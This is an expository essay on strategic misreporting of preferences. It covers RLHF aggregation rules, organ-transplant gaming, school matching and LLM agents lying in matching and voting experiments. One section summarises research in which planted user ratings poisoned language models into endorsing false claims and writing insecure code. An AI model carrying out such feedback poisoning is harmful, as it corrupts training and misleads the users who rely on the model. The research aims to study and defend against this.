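Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategy-proof method can end up with only 1/*k* of the best possible total reward, even with unlimited data. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the theorems of Gibbard and Satterthwaite. The loss can be this large when everyone has a different favourite but the same second choice, which is the case that made random dictatorship so wasteful.

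That is a worst case. With two labellers the limit is one half, but a coin toss between Anna's and Carl's favourites achieves three quarters of what the sitting room would give them. The quality a developer has to give up in practice depends on how often people's favourites conflict while a good compromise exists.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that gives up a little honesty to avoid most of this loss. It has five steps:

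1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately from that person's comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights that could plausibly have produced those comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers. Repeat this for every plausible combination of weights, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each way the model could behave by the lowest value it has under any of those medians.
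5. Choose the behaviour with the highest score.

The median limits exaggeration here for the same reason it did with the thermostat. The fourth step is the pessimistic one, and it stops the developer from choosing a behaviour that looks good only because there is little data about it.

The method needs the strong assumption that the model can adjust every feature independently of the others. The model then has as much warmth as possible if the median weight on warmth is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. Someone who likes warmth already has a positive weight, so claiming to adore it doesn't change the median's sign. In the earlier example, however, the model could get more detail only by giving up warmth, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

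Some incentive to lie remains because the developer has to estimate the weights. If a labeller likes warmth only slightly, a few chance answers could make the estimate negative, and exaggerating makes that mistake less likely. Leaving aside logarithmic terms, the most a labeller can gain is proportional to

√(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of features. Halving the possible gain therefore takes four times as many comparisons from each person. The comparisons also have to cover every way the model might behave, including ways nobody wants, because a lie could push the model towards any of them.

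The loss of quality is at most proportional to

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*),

with a further factor in the second term for how well the data cover the best behaviour. More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second, so the number of comparisons per person has to grow faster than the square of the number of labellers for both terms to vanish.

The first term relies on the median approaching the average in a large group. This is reasonable only if people's weights are spread fairly evenly around the average. Suppose 60 percent of labellers slightly dislike jokes, with a weight of −0.1, and 40 percent love them, with a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so the best model would joke, but the median stays at −0.1 however many labellers the developer hires. As with Dora and the thermostat, a rule that ignores exaggeration also ignores how strongly people really feel.

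### Groups that submit whole reward models

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share one model, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city. Each group submits a complete reward model and states how many members it has. The provider normalises the reward models, then trains the shared model to maximise everyone's total reward minus a penalty for changing it too much.

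Without payments, a group that likes some answers more than others can nearly always gain by misreporting its preferences. If even its least favourite answer has some value to the group, it can gain by scoring that answer below its true value, whatever the other groups report.

Sun and colleagues derive a condition for whether a group gains by overstating or understating its second choices. With the most common penalty, and with each group's top score fixed at 1, a group gains by overstating an answer that is worth more to it than what the trained model gives it on average, and by understating one that is worth less.

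The flatmates example illustrates both cases. If each person's favourite plan is worth 1, the sitting room (B) is worth 0.67. The table uses a moderate penalty, and the model starts out equally likely to choose any plan.

| | A | B | C | Anna's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Carl are honest | 21% | 58% | 21% | 0.60 |
| Anna scores B at 1 | 11% | 79% | 11% | 0.63 |
| Anna and an ally are honest | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.81 |
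| Anna and the ally score B at 0 | 94% | 2% | 5% | 0.95 |

When Anna is alone against Carl, she overstates how much she likes B, because that makes the study less likely. When another flatmate shares her preferences, the study is already unlikely and B is the main rival to the music room she wants, so both understate how much they like B.

Sun and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule to make honest reporting the best strategy. They prove that for many common penalties, only rules in this family do this, much as Laffont and Green found for public goods.

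To calculate a group's payment, the provider needs to know what model it would have trained without that group, so ten groups would require ten extra training runs. The provider could instead compare the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra runs but no longer guarantees that groups report honestly. It could also stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may leave the provider paying some of the groups.

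The researchers tested the rule on Llama-2 7B, a fairly small language model from 2023, with two simulated groups. In one test, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted funny ones. The first group did better when it overstated its size or exaggerated how much its tastes differed from the other group's, but the payments outweighed these gains. To save computing time, the researchers chose among blends of two trained models instead of training a new one for each report. The experiment supports the calculation, but it doesn't show whether real organisations would think of these lies, because the researchers supplied them.

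Charging participants works better with a company's departments than with individual labellers, who expect to be paid for their work. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid such charges for this reason, describing them as often impractical.

### A more proportional average

Developers can also estimate a separate model of each person's preferences and combine the models directly. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the ordinary average of preference vectors, which treated minorities badly in the self-driving car example, with the *angular mean*. This is the direction with the smallest total squared angle to everyone's vectors, with each group weighted by its size.

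With two groups, the angular mean divides the angle between their vectors in proportion to their sizes. A minority of 30 percent wins 30 percent of the disputed cases, whether the vectors are 90 or 150 degrees apart. Under the ordinary average it would win fewer, especially at the wider angle. In three real datasets, people agreed so much that every method gave proportional results. The angular mean did noticeably better than the ordinary average only after the researchers selected people who disagreed more.

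Baharav and colleagues assume that each person's vector is known, so the angular mean doesn't give people a reason to report their own vectors honestly. If two groups' true vectors are at right angles and the minority reports honestly, the 70 percent majority can report a vector 39 degrees further from the minority's than its true one. The angular mean then lies on the majority's true direction, as if the minority had been ignored.

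### Steering a model through user ratings

Companies also train on ratings from ordinary users, who have more reason than hired labellers to care what the model does. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and rate the answers up or down. They then trained small open models on a mix of this user's ratings and ordinary ones.

When 200 of 2,000 ratings came from the manipulative user, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65 percent of two-choice questions, compared with 5 percent before. Its general ability hardly changed. When the model had to answer in its own words, the same number of ratings had no effect on what it wrote about the animal, and even 5,000 out of 10,000 led it to repeat false claims in only 16 percent of answers. The effect was stronger when the model wrote code, where 200 ratings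 were enough to make an insecure practice appear in 60 percent of its code.

Adding honest ratings protected the model less than one might expect. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose a false piece of financial news in 73 percent of two-choice questions, compared with 34 percent without the planted ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings did little to cancel the planted ones because they pushed the model in unrelated directions. Dora's influence on the thermostat shrinks as the group grows because everybody reports on the same temperature, but a user who rates answers on a subject nobody else asks about doesn't face that opposition.

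This was closer to sabotage than to exaggerating a preference, and it took place in a laboratory. Commercial systems may filter ratings in ways that Hillel and colleagues couldn't test.

### How closely the theory fits real training

Strategic labellers in these models care about the finished AI and know how the developer will use their answers, but hired labellers may do neither. Someone who is paid to compare answers and never uses the product has little to gain from changing it, and is probably more tempted to work carelessly than to answer strategically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattention, strategy and ideology as ways labellers can distort feedback, and adds that the company's contracts determine who the labellers are. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts users and red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave)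 among those who may want to steer the model.

A developer can also pay labellers in ways that encourage honesty. One old method rewards two labellers when their answers match. This discourages careless work, but a labeller with unusual tastes would earn more by hiding them.

A common practice already limits the effect of some false labels. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. With three labellers, a single false label matters only if the other two disagree. However, this also discards how divided the labellers were, so a narrow majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

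The instructions given to labellers can change their labels without anyone lying. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which showing people one video of what an AI could do significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. A developer could use such a video to help labellers judge accurately or to push them towards the answers it wants.

The choice of labellers matters at least as much. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the labellers represent the population the model will serve, but a developer who hires from one country or one profession has no reason to expect them to. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that whoever decides who enters the labelling pool also decides how much weight different people's preferences get.

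## How far people and their AI agents exaggerate in practice

The flatmates in these examples calculate perfectly and lie whenever it benefits them. Real people are less predictable, and their exaggeration is hard to detect because a researcher who sees only a report can't tell how much the person really wanted something. Some of the best evidence comes from institutions that changed their rules so that exaggerating started or stopped benefiting people.

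### Liver patients in intensive care

Transplant waiting lists ration organs by need. An impartial system ranks the patients, but it relies on evidence from doctors who are loyal to their own patients. Until March 1, 2002, doctors in the United States could easily exaggerate a liver patient's need, because a patient in intensive care went ahead of every local patient who wasn't, and the hospital decided who was in intensive care.

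*Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) relays newspaper reports that some intensive-care patients at a Chicago hospital spent weekends at home, and that one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. The hospital later paid a $2 million fine.

The new rule ranked patients by a score based on three blood tests, and intensive care no longer counted. Snyder found that the share of transplant recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4 percent in the year before the change to 13.4 percent in the year after. With about 5,300 transplants a year, that is roughly 580 fewer patients. Recipients' average score rose from 18.3 to 20.0, which means they were sicker. Sicker patients should need more intensive care, so the fall is hard to explain unless hospitals had been using intensive care to move people up the list.

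Hospitals had more reason to exaggerate if they had local rivals, because livers went first to patients in the area where the donor died. About half of the 50 areas had only one transplant centre.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with one centre | 14% | 10% |
| Recipients from intensive care, areas with several centres | 27% | 14% |
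| Average score of those recipients, areas with one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average score of those recipients, areas with several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Before the change, areas with several centres put more patients in intensive care, and those patients were healthier. Most of the difference disappeared afterwards. Even a centre without rivals had some reason to exaggerate under the old rule, because a liver could leave the area if no local patient needed continuous care.

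The exaggeration seems to have done little harm to the ranking. If competing centres had been getting livers for fairly healthy patients by exaggerating, the average recipient in their areas should have become noticeably sicker once the exaggeration stopped. Snyder found no such effect, probably because each centre put its own sickest patients in intensive care, so the centres' exaggerations largely cancelled out. Anna and Carl's exaggerations also cancelled out, but they lost their compromise. In the liver case, the sickest patients still got the livers, and the waste was in unnecessary intensive care.

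Snyder warns that the comparison between areas doesn't prove that competition caused the exaggeration, because areas with several centres may differ in other ways. The sudden fall after the rule changed is stronger evidence. Heart waiting lists showed a similar pattern a few years earlier. *Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage 'gaming' of the waiting list?* reports that areas with more competition listed more patients in the most severe category, and that the link weakened after stricter criteria took effect in 1999.

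### Treating heart patients to raise their priority

In October 2018, the United States replaced its three priority levels for donor hearts with six. A patient's level depends partly on their treatment, on the assumption that sicker patients get more drastic treatment. A balloon pump, a temporary device in the main artery that helps the heart circulate blood, normally puts a patient at level 2. A patient with a longer-lasting implanted pump is usually at level 4.

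The share of patients kept alive with a balloon pump until their transplant rose from 7.0 to 24.9 percent after a new rule moved patients with these pumps towards the front of the queue. In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) cite this rise as evidence of what they call the "device game". Part of it would probably have happened even if doctors had treated everyone as before, because the rule also gave priority to patients who would have had pumps anyway.

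New listings are a better test because priority can't affect who appears among them in the same way. *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers* (Parker, Chung and colleagues, 2020) compared 1,567 patients listed in the first months after the change with 1,606 listed in the same months a year earlier. The share with balloon pumps rose by 4 percentage points, while the share on low doses of heart-stimulating drugs fell by 18 points. The share of patients at level 2 after the change was 14 percentage points higher than the researchers predicted by sorting the earlier patients under the new rules.

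A comparison with hospitals that had no reason to respond to the change is even more convincing. *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020) covers 14 cardiac intensive care units, seven at American transplant centres and seven in Canada or at American hospitals that don't perform transplants. The patients had severe heart failure and weren't getting enough blood to their organs. At the transplant centres, the share of these patients who received temporary mechanical support rose from 25 percent (32 of 126) before the change to 43 percent (52 of 122) afterwards. At the other units, it stayed at 24 percent.

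At their old rate, the transplant centres would have used the devices on about 31 of the later patients, so the rule change may account for around 21 extra treatments. These numbers are small, and we can't tell from them which patients would have done without the device. But a general improvement in technology should have affected the other units too.

A doctor who uses a balloon pump for this purpose still reports accurately, because the patient really has the device. The doctor has changed the facts to suit the rule, much as Anna did when she taught herself to hate comedies. Exaggerating this way puts the patient at risk, because balloon pumps can cause bleeding or reduce the blood supply to other organs. Such risks can keep people honest when they are large compared with the gain from a false signal, but a new heart is worth a great deal of risk.

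Loyal doctors may therefore be serving their patients well. Under the earlier three-level system, some centres treated patients far more aggressively than others, according to research described in Cardiovascular Business' *JACC study*. Candidates at the most aggressive centres typically waited 146 days for a heart, compared with 412 at the least aggressive, and more of them survived. OPTN, the network that runs the American system, recognises in its ethics paper *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* that doctors may feel compelled to escalate treatment to keep their own patients from being disadvantaged when other doctors escalate.

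The new rule may still have been an improvement. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* looks at high-urgency patients who were not on the most drastic form of life support. After the change, fewer of them died or deteriorated while waiting, and survival three years after a transplant stayed about the same. The paper suggests that the rule now sends more hearts to the sickest patients, as intended, and that better devices keep alive some people who would once have been too ill for a transplant. So some of the increase in device use reflects real need, which can't be separated from exaggeration in the national figures.

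### Claims that nobody checks in time

Doctors can also request an exception by arguing that a patient is sicker than the standard criteria suggest. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) examined every such request for adults who joined the heart transplant list between October 2018 and May 2025. Centres made at least one request for 11,508 of the 30,369 patients, or 38 percent.

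A patient moves up the list as soon as the centre submits the request. A regional board reviews it later, and the form typically takes three days to arrive. By then, 26 percent of the patients with requests had received a heart. The board later denied the requests of 174 of them.

Many of them would have been much further down the list without an exception. Of the 86 who got a heart at level 2, half belonged at level 4 and another 24 at level 6, the lowest active level. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 163 of the hearts could have gone to any of 11,374 other candidates. About 1.4 percent of those candidates died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks, though each heart could have saved only one of them.

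Erlanson and Kleiner's rule deters lying by checking decisive claims before acting on them and giving liars the outcome they didn't want. The heart allocation system checks claims too late to do this, because a transplanted heart can't be taken back. A transplant centre therefore still has a reason to make a request that it expects to be denied.

This doesn't show that most exception requests are exaggerated. The boards approved 96.9 percent of them, which could mean that doctors are mostly honest or that the boards are lenient. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* compares death rates among patients waiting for a heart. At the two most urgent levels, patients with exceptions died less often than patients who met the standard criteria, which suggests some exaggeration. But they still died much more often than patients at lower levels, so moving them down would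 have been a worse mistake than leaving them where they were. At levels 3 and 4, patients with exceptions died more often than the others, so doctors had, if anything, understated their need.

Anagnostides and colleagues recommend random audits, penalties for treatment that a centre can't justify, and less reliance on evidence that doctors control. The liver reform is a good precedent for relying less on such evidence, because a blood test is much harder to manipulate than the choice of ward. They also favour a continuous score over a few broad levels, because with levels, one extra device can move a patient past hundreds of others. A small change in treatment should change a continuous score only slightly, so doctors could still manipulate it but would usually gain less each time.

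### Choosing courses and dividing budgets

Transplant records don't include what doctors honestly thought of each patient. Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon had data closer to honest opinions in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (2012), a study of how Harvard Business School allocated course places. They could compare the rankings students submitted with the students' own answers about which courses they really preferred.

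The school assigned courses by draft. A computer put the students in random order and gave each one the highest-ranked course on their list that still had room. It then went through the students in reverse order for the second course, and so on.

Suppose Anna and Carl are the last two students to choose, each needs two courses, and every course has one place left. They pick in the order Anna, Carl, Carl, Anna. Anna's favourite is a history seminar that Carl doesn't want, and her second choice is a negotiation course that is Carl's favourite. If Anna picks honestly, she gets the seminar, Carl takes negotiation and finance, and she has to take whatever is left. She does best to overstate her preference for negotiation by ranking it first, because Carl then takes two other courses and the seminar is still there for her last pick.

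Budish and Cantillon found that students exaggerated their preferences when choosing courses, and that this made students worse off overall. Popular courses filled up sooner, and students who put off choosing a favourite course sometimes lost their chance to take it.

Students can't gain by lying under a strategy-proof rule that has them take turns in random order, each filling a whole timetable at once. But Budish and Cantillon calculated that students would have done worse under this rule than under the draft, even with all the lying. The student who goes first takes a fifth or tenth course that they barely want, though it might be somebody else's favourite. The draft spreads the good choices around, and this mattered more than the losses from exaggeration. An assistant's designer should therefore compare the results people actually get under each rule before accepting much worse results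 to prevent lying.

In a laboratory experiment, Clemens Puppe and Jana Rollmann (2021) asked groups to divide a budget between several projects, using either the mean of the members' proposals or a version of the median. Participants exaggerated more under the mean, as theory predicts. Krajbich's students likewise misreported their preferences, understating the value of a shared good when nothing discouraged it. In both cases, the participants played for modest sums and had the rules explained to them, so the results show what people do once they understand the incentive. They are weaker evidence of how many people in an ordinary household would notice it.

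### Lying when honesty is best

People also misreport their preferences when they have nothing to gain. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on school admissions, where one of two rules rewards lying and the other doesn't.

Suppose Anna, Carl and Dora apply to three schools, X, Y and Z, which have one place each. Anna prefers X, then Y, then Z. Carl's first choice is X, where he has priority over Anna. Dora's first choice is Y, where Anna has priority over her.

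Under the *Boston rule*, which Boston used for years, each school first considers only the students who ranked it first, and its decisions are final. If Anna is honest, Carl gets X, Dora gets Y and Anna gets Z. If she pretends Y is her favourite, she gets in because she has priority there.

Under *deferred acceptance*, a school's decisions stay provisional until the end. When X turns Anna down, she applies to Y, which drops Dora and takes Anna without her having to lie. In general, no student can gain by submitting a false ranking under this rule.

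Many people lie about their preferences even when lying can't help them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which only 45 to 55 percent of participants gave their true ranking under deferred acceptance, a rule that never rewards lying. Participants were more honest under a variation called *efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*, which sets aside priorities that block other students without helping the student who holds them. Under this variation, 65 to 70 percent were honest, even though lying sometimes helps.

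Most of these participants were students. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) tested parents, who might take school rankings more seriously, and again found substantial misreporting under every rule, including deferred acceptance. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain it, because about 88 percent of the parents passed a quiz on how the rule worked. Many of the false rankings were probably harmless. If Anna knows that she can't get into X, leaving it off her list changes nothing. When the researchers counted only the false rankings that mattered, they found significantly fewer under deferred acceptance than under the other rules.

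Students also have good reasons to misreport under real versions of deferred acceptance. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) points out that many admission systems limit how many schools a student can list. A student who lists only schools that are hard to get into risks getting no place, so deferred acceptance is no longer strategy-proof under such a limit.

Experiments have also found that some people stay honest, or lie badly, when a well-chosen lie would help them. Hoshino and colleagues describe one in which many participants lied under the Boston rule but didn't find the lies that would have helped them most, even after repeated practice.

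So proving that a shared assistant's rule is strategy-proof doesn't guarantee honest reports. If Anna doesn't believe that the median protects her, she may still tell the thermostat 35 degrees. The median would make her lie harmless to everyone else, which is perhaps a more dependable benefit than her honesty. An assistant also shouldn't treat every inaccurate report as an attempt to cheat.

### Who gains from strategic skill

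A rule that rewards exaggeration gives more influence to people who are good at it. Andrew Eggers and Nick Vivyan looked for differences in this skill among British voters in *Who Votes More Strategically?* (2020).

In a British general election, the candidate with the most votes in each constituency wins its seat. A voter whose favourite party has no chance locally can often do better by voting tactically for the more acceptable of the two leading parties. Eggers and Vivyan used surveys of how much people liked each party, and the likely result in each constituency, to work out who would benefit from abandoning their favourite. They then compared how often people did so when it would help them and when it wouldn't. This is a better measure than counting tactical votes, because supporters of small parties have more opportunities to vote tactically.

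Older voters were more strategic than younger ones, and richer voters more than poorer ones. Education made little difference. The age and income gaps were smaller than those in turnout but went in the same direction, so strategic voting added to the advantage older and richer people already had.

The survey doesn't show why, but older people have seen more elections, and political campaigns may give some groups more advice about tactical voting. The result undermines the idea that everyone's exaggerations cancel out. The liver centres' exaggerations roughly cancelled because most centres with rivals seem to have behaved alike. If Anna exaggerates more skilfully than Carl, the sum rule gives her the music room more often, even though the assistant applies the same rule to both.

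One of the main arguments for strategy-proof school admissions is that they protect families who don't know how to strategize. The high rates of misreporting under deferred acceptance weaken this argument only a little. Families who misreport needlessly sometimes hurt themselves, but nobody can take their place at a school by misreporting more cleverly.

### Reports to algorithms

Unlike hospitals and voters, who deal with written rules, users of a recommendation system usually have to guess how it works, but they still adapt to it. For a laboratory experiment described in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Sarah Cen and colleagues built a music player. They told some participants that its algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes", and told others that it relied mainly on how long they listened to each song. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times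 as much as the second.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they adjusted their behaviour on real platforms to change what they would see later. Some ignored things they liked because they didn't want to see too much of the same. A system that interpreted this as a lack of interest would underestimate how much they enjoyed those things.

Cen and colleagues gave their participants an account of how the algorithm worked, which real platforms seldom do so clearly, and people's reports of their own habits may be unreliable. The motive also differs from Anna's. A person who skips a song to improve their own recommendations is teaching the system, as a human is supposed to do in the assistance game with one principal, and takes nothing from other listeners. The same habits would become a problem if the system pooled everyone's behaviour to make a single choice, such as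 what music to play in a shared living room.

People can also tell an AI too little. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in 2026, 500 participants described medical symptoms, and their reports were less useful when they expected an AI to read them. This under-reporting had no obvious strategic purpose, since a patient normally does better when the reader has the relevant facts.

If an AI that ranks patients by need assumes that everyone exaggerates and discounts their claims, it will underestimate the needs of patients who say too little. Asking more specific questions would probably help these patients more than estimating more accurately how much people exaggerate.

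### Language models in matching markets

People may soon let AI agents make some of these reports. An agent might understand the aggregation rule better than its owner, which could make it more honest if the rule is strategy-proof and less honest if it isn't.

Hoshino and colleagues tested this with two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents each received a list of true preferences and submitted a ranking, and a matching rule then assigned each agent one of five places. The researchers described the same problem as a job market, high-school admissions or nursery places, used five sets of preferences, and ran each combination 100 times. All the agents knew each other's preferences, which made it as easy as possible for them to find a lie that would get them a better place.

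The table compares the agents with people in earlier experiments. *Random serial dictatorship* lets participants choose in random order, and *top trading cycles* lets them exchange their priorities.

| Rule | Can a lie pay? | Honest people | Honest AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | about 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | about 70% | 87% |
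| Random serial dictatorship | No | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Top trading cycles | No | 56–96% | mostly 70–90% for Gemini |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the agents had the same instructions and faced the same preferences as the people. The agents were more honest than people under both rules. They were more honest under deferred acceptance than under the adjusted version, while people were more honest under the adjusted version. So the agents' behaviour followed the actual incentives more closely.

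Under the Boston rule, where lying often helps, the agents lied much more. The researchers compared each liar's result with what that agent would have received if everyone had been honest. In the cases they examined, liars often got a better place, and some agents gained at the expense of others. This comparison somewhat overstates the skill involved, since an agent's result also depends on the others' lies.

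The agents were much worse at lying under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. Few gained by lying, and it often left them worse off, even when their preferences allowed a profitable lie. Hoshino and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents misunderstood the rule or tried to be too clever.

Under top trading cycles, no agent could gain by lying, but Gemini's agents often lied anyway. Removing the motive to lie doesn't protect a group from agents that misjudge their own interests. When everyone is honest, the rule always produces an efficient result, meaning that nobody could get a better place without somebody else getting a worse one, but in some versions of the job market, fewer than half of the results were efficient.

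Honesty also varied with how the problem was described, even though the rules stayed the same. Across all the mechanisms, 58 percent of reports were honest in the job market, compared with 62 percent in each of the two school settings. GPT's agents lied noticeably more in the job market. The model may have learned from its training text that people present themselves strategically when they look for work, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

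Two features of the design make it hard to apply these percentages to a shared assistant. GPT-5.2 ran without the extra reasoning such models can do before answering, so an agent that used it might find more of the lies that would benefit it. The agents also sometimes named the rules and mentioned their best strategies, although the instructions included neither, so they may have been recalling textbooks. Economists have written a great deal about deferred acceptance, but nobody has written about the rule that Anna and Carl's assistant might use, so an agent would have to work out for itself whether honesty was best.

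### Language models as voters

Strategic voting by AI agents can be tested precisely, because a researcher can try every possible ballot and find out exactly which lies would have worked. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with 600 small elections, which have five voters and three to five candidates and span five voting rules. In half of the elections, the model's voter could get a winner it liked better by lying, while in the rest no lie would help.

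The test distinguishes between finding the best lie, finding one that helps a little, trying to lie and failing, and lying when nothing can be gained, all of which could be called "strategic". The instructions also vary. The model is asked for an honest ballot in one version, reminded that honest voting matters in another, and asked to get the best winner it can in the other two.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published their test before running it on any language model, so it doesn't yet show how often models find profitable lies. They did calculate that, in elections where a profitable lie existed, a ballot chosen at random would be profitable 22 percent of the time. A model would have to do clearly better than that to show strategic skill.

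| Voting rule | Chance that a random ballot is a profitable lie |
|---|---|
| Borda count (points for each place in the ranking) | 13% |
| Approval voting | 19% |
| Copeland's rule (the most wins in head-to-head contests) | 22% |
| Plurality | 27% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 30% |

Finding a profitable lie is NP-hard in the worst case under instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote. But in elections this small, when a profitable lie exists, a random ballot is more likely to succeed under instant-runoff voting than under the other rules.

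The test also gives the model everyone else's ballots, which a real voter rarely sees. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically with limited information. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count fairly easily but had trouble with instant-runoff voting, the reverse of what the table shows. An agent's success at lying may therefore depend more on what it knows about the other voters than on how well it calculates.

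## What changes when each assistant serves its owner

Suppose Anna and Carl stop sharing an assistant and each buy one that is loyal to its owner. Neither assistant weighs its owner's wants against anyone else's, so Anna and Carl no longer have to compete for an assistant's help. But they still have only one living room, and the two assistants must agree on what to do with it.

### Telling a loyal assistant the truth

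Suppose Anna's assistant picks the option that scores highest in her report. An honest report then gets her the option she wants most, so lying can never help her. Anna is a dictator in the sense used in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. That would be unfair to Carl if they shared the assistant, but he can have his own, which picks the option that scores highest in his report.

Lying to her own assistant can also hurt Anna. When she and Carl were choosing a film, she got her western by pretending that comedies were worthless to her. If she tells her assistant the same thing and no western is available, she may end up watching a documentary when she would have preferred a comedy.

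Anna can also tell a loyal assistant things that she would hide from a shared one. For example, she can say that she would happily accept the sitting room, and the assistant can keep this from Carl.

An owner should be honest with her assistant even if she wants it to bluff for her, because a lie could only make it use the wrong strategy. The revelation principle rests on the same reasoning. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, point out that anyone with a reason to lie to such a helper would already have had "an incentive to lie to himself".

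This assumes the assistant is a good strategist and willing to bluff. If it passes on to Carl whatever Anna tells it, she can mislead him only by misleading the assistant too. An owner may therefore be less truthful with an assistant that is strictly honest with outsiders.

### Two assistants bargain over the living room

The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is a standard model of what the two assistants might agree on. Each person's gain is their utility from the agreement minus their utility if the talks failed. The solution is the agreement that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible, and it can be a lottery. If Anna multiplies all her numbers by nine, every product becomes nine times as large and the agreement stays the same. The assistants therefore don't need a common unit, and a utility monster, real or fake, gets no advantage.

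Suppose both flatmates get zero utility if the talks fail. If both assistants report honestly, the product of the flatmates' utilities is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the sitting room (B). A coin toss between the music room (A) and the study (C) gives only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and no other lottery does as well as B, so the assistants agree on B.

Anna can still gain if her assistant understates how much she likes the compromise. B is really worth two thirds as much to her as A. Suppose the assistant claims that it is worth only 0.4 as much, while Carl's reports honestly. If the agreement is A with probability *p* and B otherwise, the product of the reported gains is proportional to

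(0.4 + 0.6*p*)(1 − *p*).

This is largest at *p* = 1/6. Anna's true utility is then 0.6/6 + 0.4 × 5/6 = 0.433, and Carl's is 0.4 × 5/6 = 0.333. If both assistants make the same claim about B, a coin toss between A and C beats B on both reported utilities, so each flatmate's true utility is 0.3.

| | Carl's assistant is honest | Carl's assistant exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's assistant is honest | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.333, 0.433 |
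| Anna's assistant exaggerates | 0.433, 0.333 | 0.3, 0.3 |

When the flatmates shared an assistant, each did better by exaggerating whatever the other did, which made their situation a prisoner's dilemma. With separate assistants, Anna does better by exaggerating only if Carl's side is honest. If Carl's side exaggerates, she gets 0.333 by being honest and 0.3 by exaggerating. This is a game of *chicken*, with two equilibria in which one side exaggerates and the other is honest. In a third equilibrium, each side exaggerates half the time, and each flatmate averages 0.367.

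Bargaining also limits how much a single liar can take. Under the sum rule with one unit of utility each, Anna's lie gave her 0.6 and left Carl with nothing. Under bargaining, Carl loses 0.067 to the same kind of lie.

Her assistant could exaggerate a little more. If it claims that B is worth just over a third as much as A, she gets A with a probability of nearly 1/4, which brings her close to 0.45 and leaves Carl with about 0.3. If it claims anything below a third, B drops out and the coin toss gives her 0.3. The lie that helps her most is therefore only slightly smaller than one that backfires, and to find it, her assistant has to know what Carl's will report.

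### When everyone misstates their wants

Economists have studied this kind of misreporting since the 1970s. In the simplest case, two people divide a sum of money. Suppose Anna and Carl have 100 euros to split and get nothing if they disagree. Anna's utility is the amount she receives. Carl dislikes risk, and his utility is the square root of the amount he receives. If both are honest, the Nash solution gives Anna 67 euros and Carl 33, because someone who dislikes risk will accept less to avoid the chance of getting nothing. If Carl pretends to have the same attitude to risk as Anna, he gets 50.

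*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) analysed this problem in general. According to the summary in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), everyone's dominant strategy is to claim the least aversion to risk that anyone would believe. When there is only one good to divide, it is split equally. The reports then contain no information about how people really feel, but few would call the result unfair.

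With several goods, people can also misstate which ones they prefer. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) considered a market in which two people have equal incomes and prices adjust until demand matches supply. Sobel proved that, for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's, any division this market could produce from people's true preferences is also an equilibrium outcome when they lie. Loyal assistants could therefore end up close to the division that would result from giving each person an equal budget of points.

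The living room is a less promising case because both flatmates must share one plan. Kıbrıs extends the analysis to public goods and finds that some equilibria in which people lie are still efficient. But without a further assumption about preferences, an equilibrium can be inefficient, meaning that another outcome would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off.

### Worthwhile deals that fall through

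Suppose Anna wants to sell her piano and Carl might buy it. Each knows what it is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, if all of the following are true:

- The two values are independent, and each can lie anywhere in a continuous range.
- The ranges overlap, so nobody knows beforehand whether a sale makes sense.
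- Either side can refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it.
- No outsider adds money.

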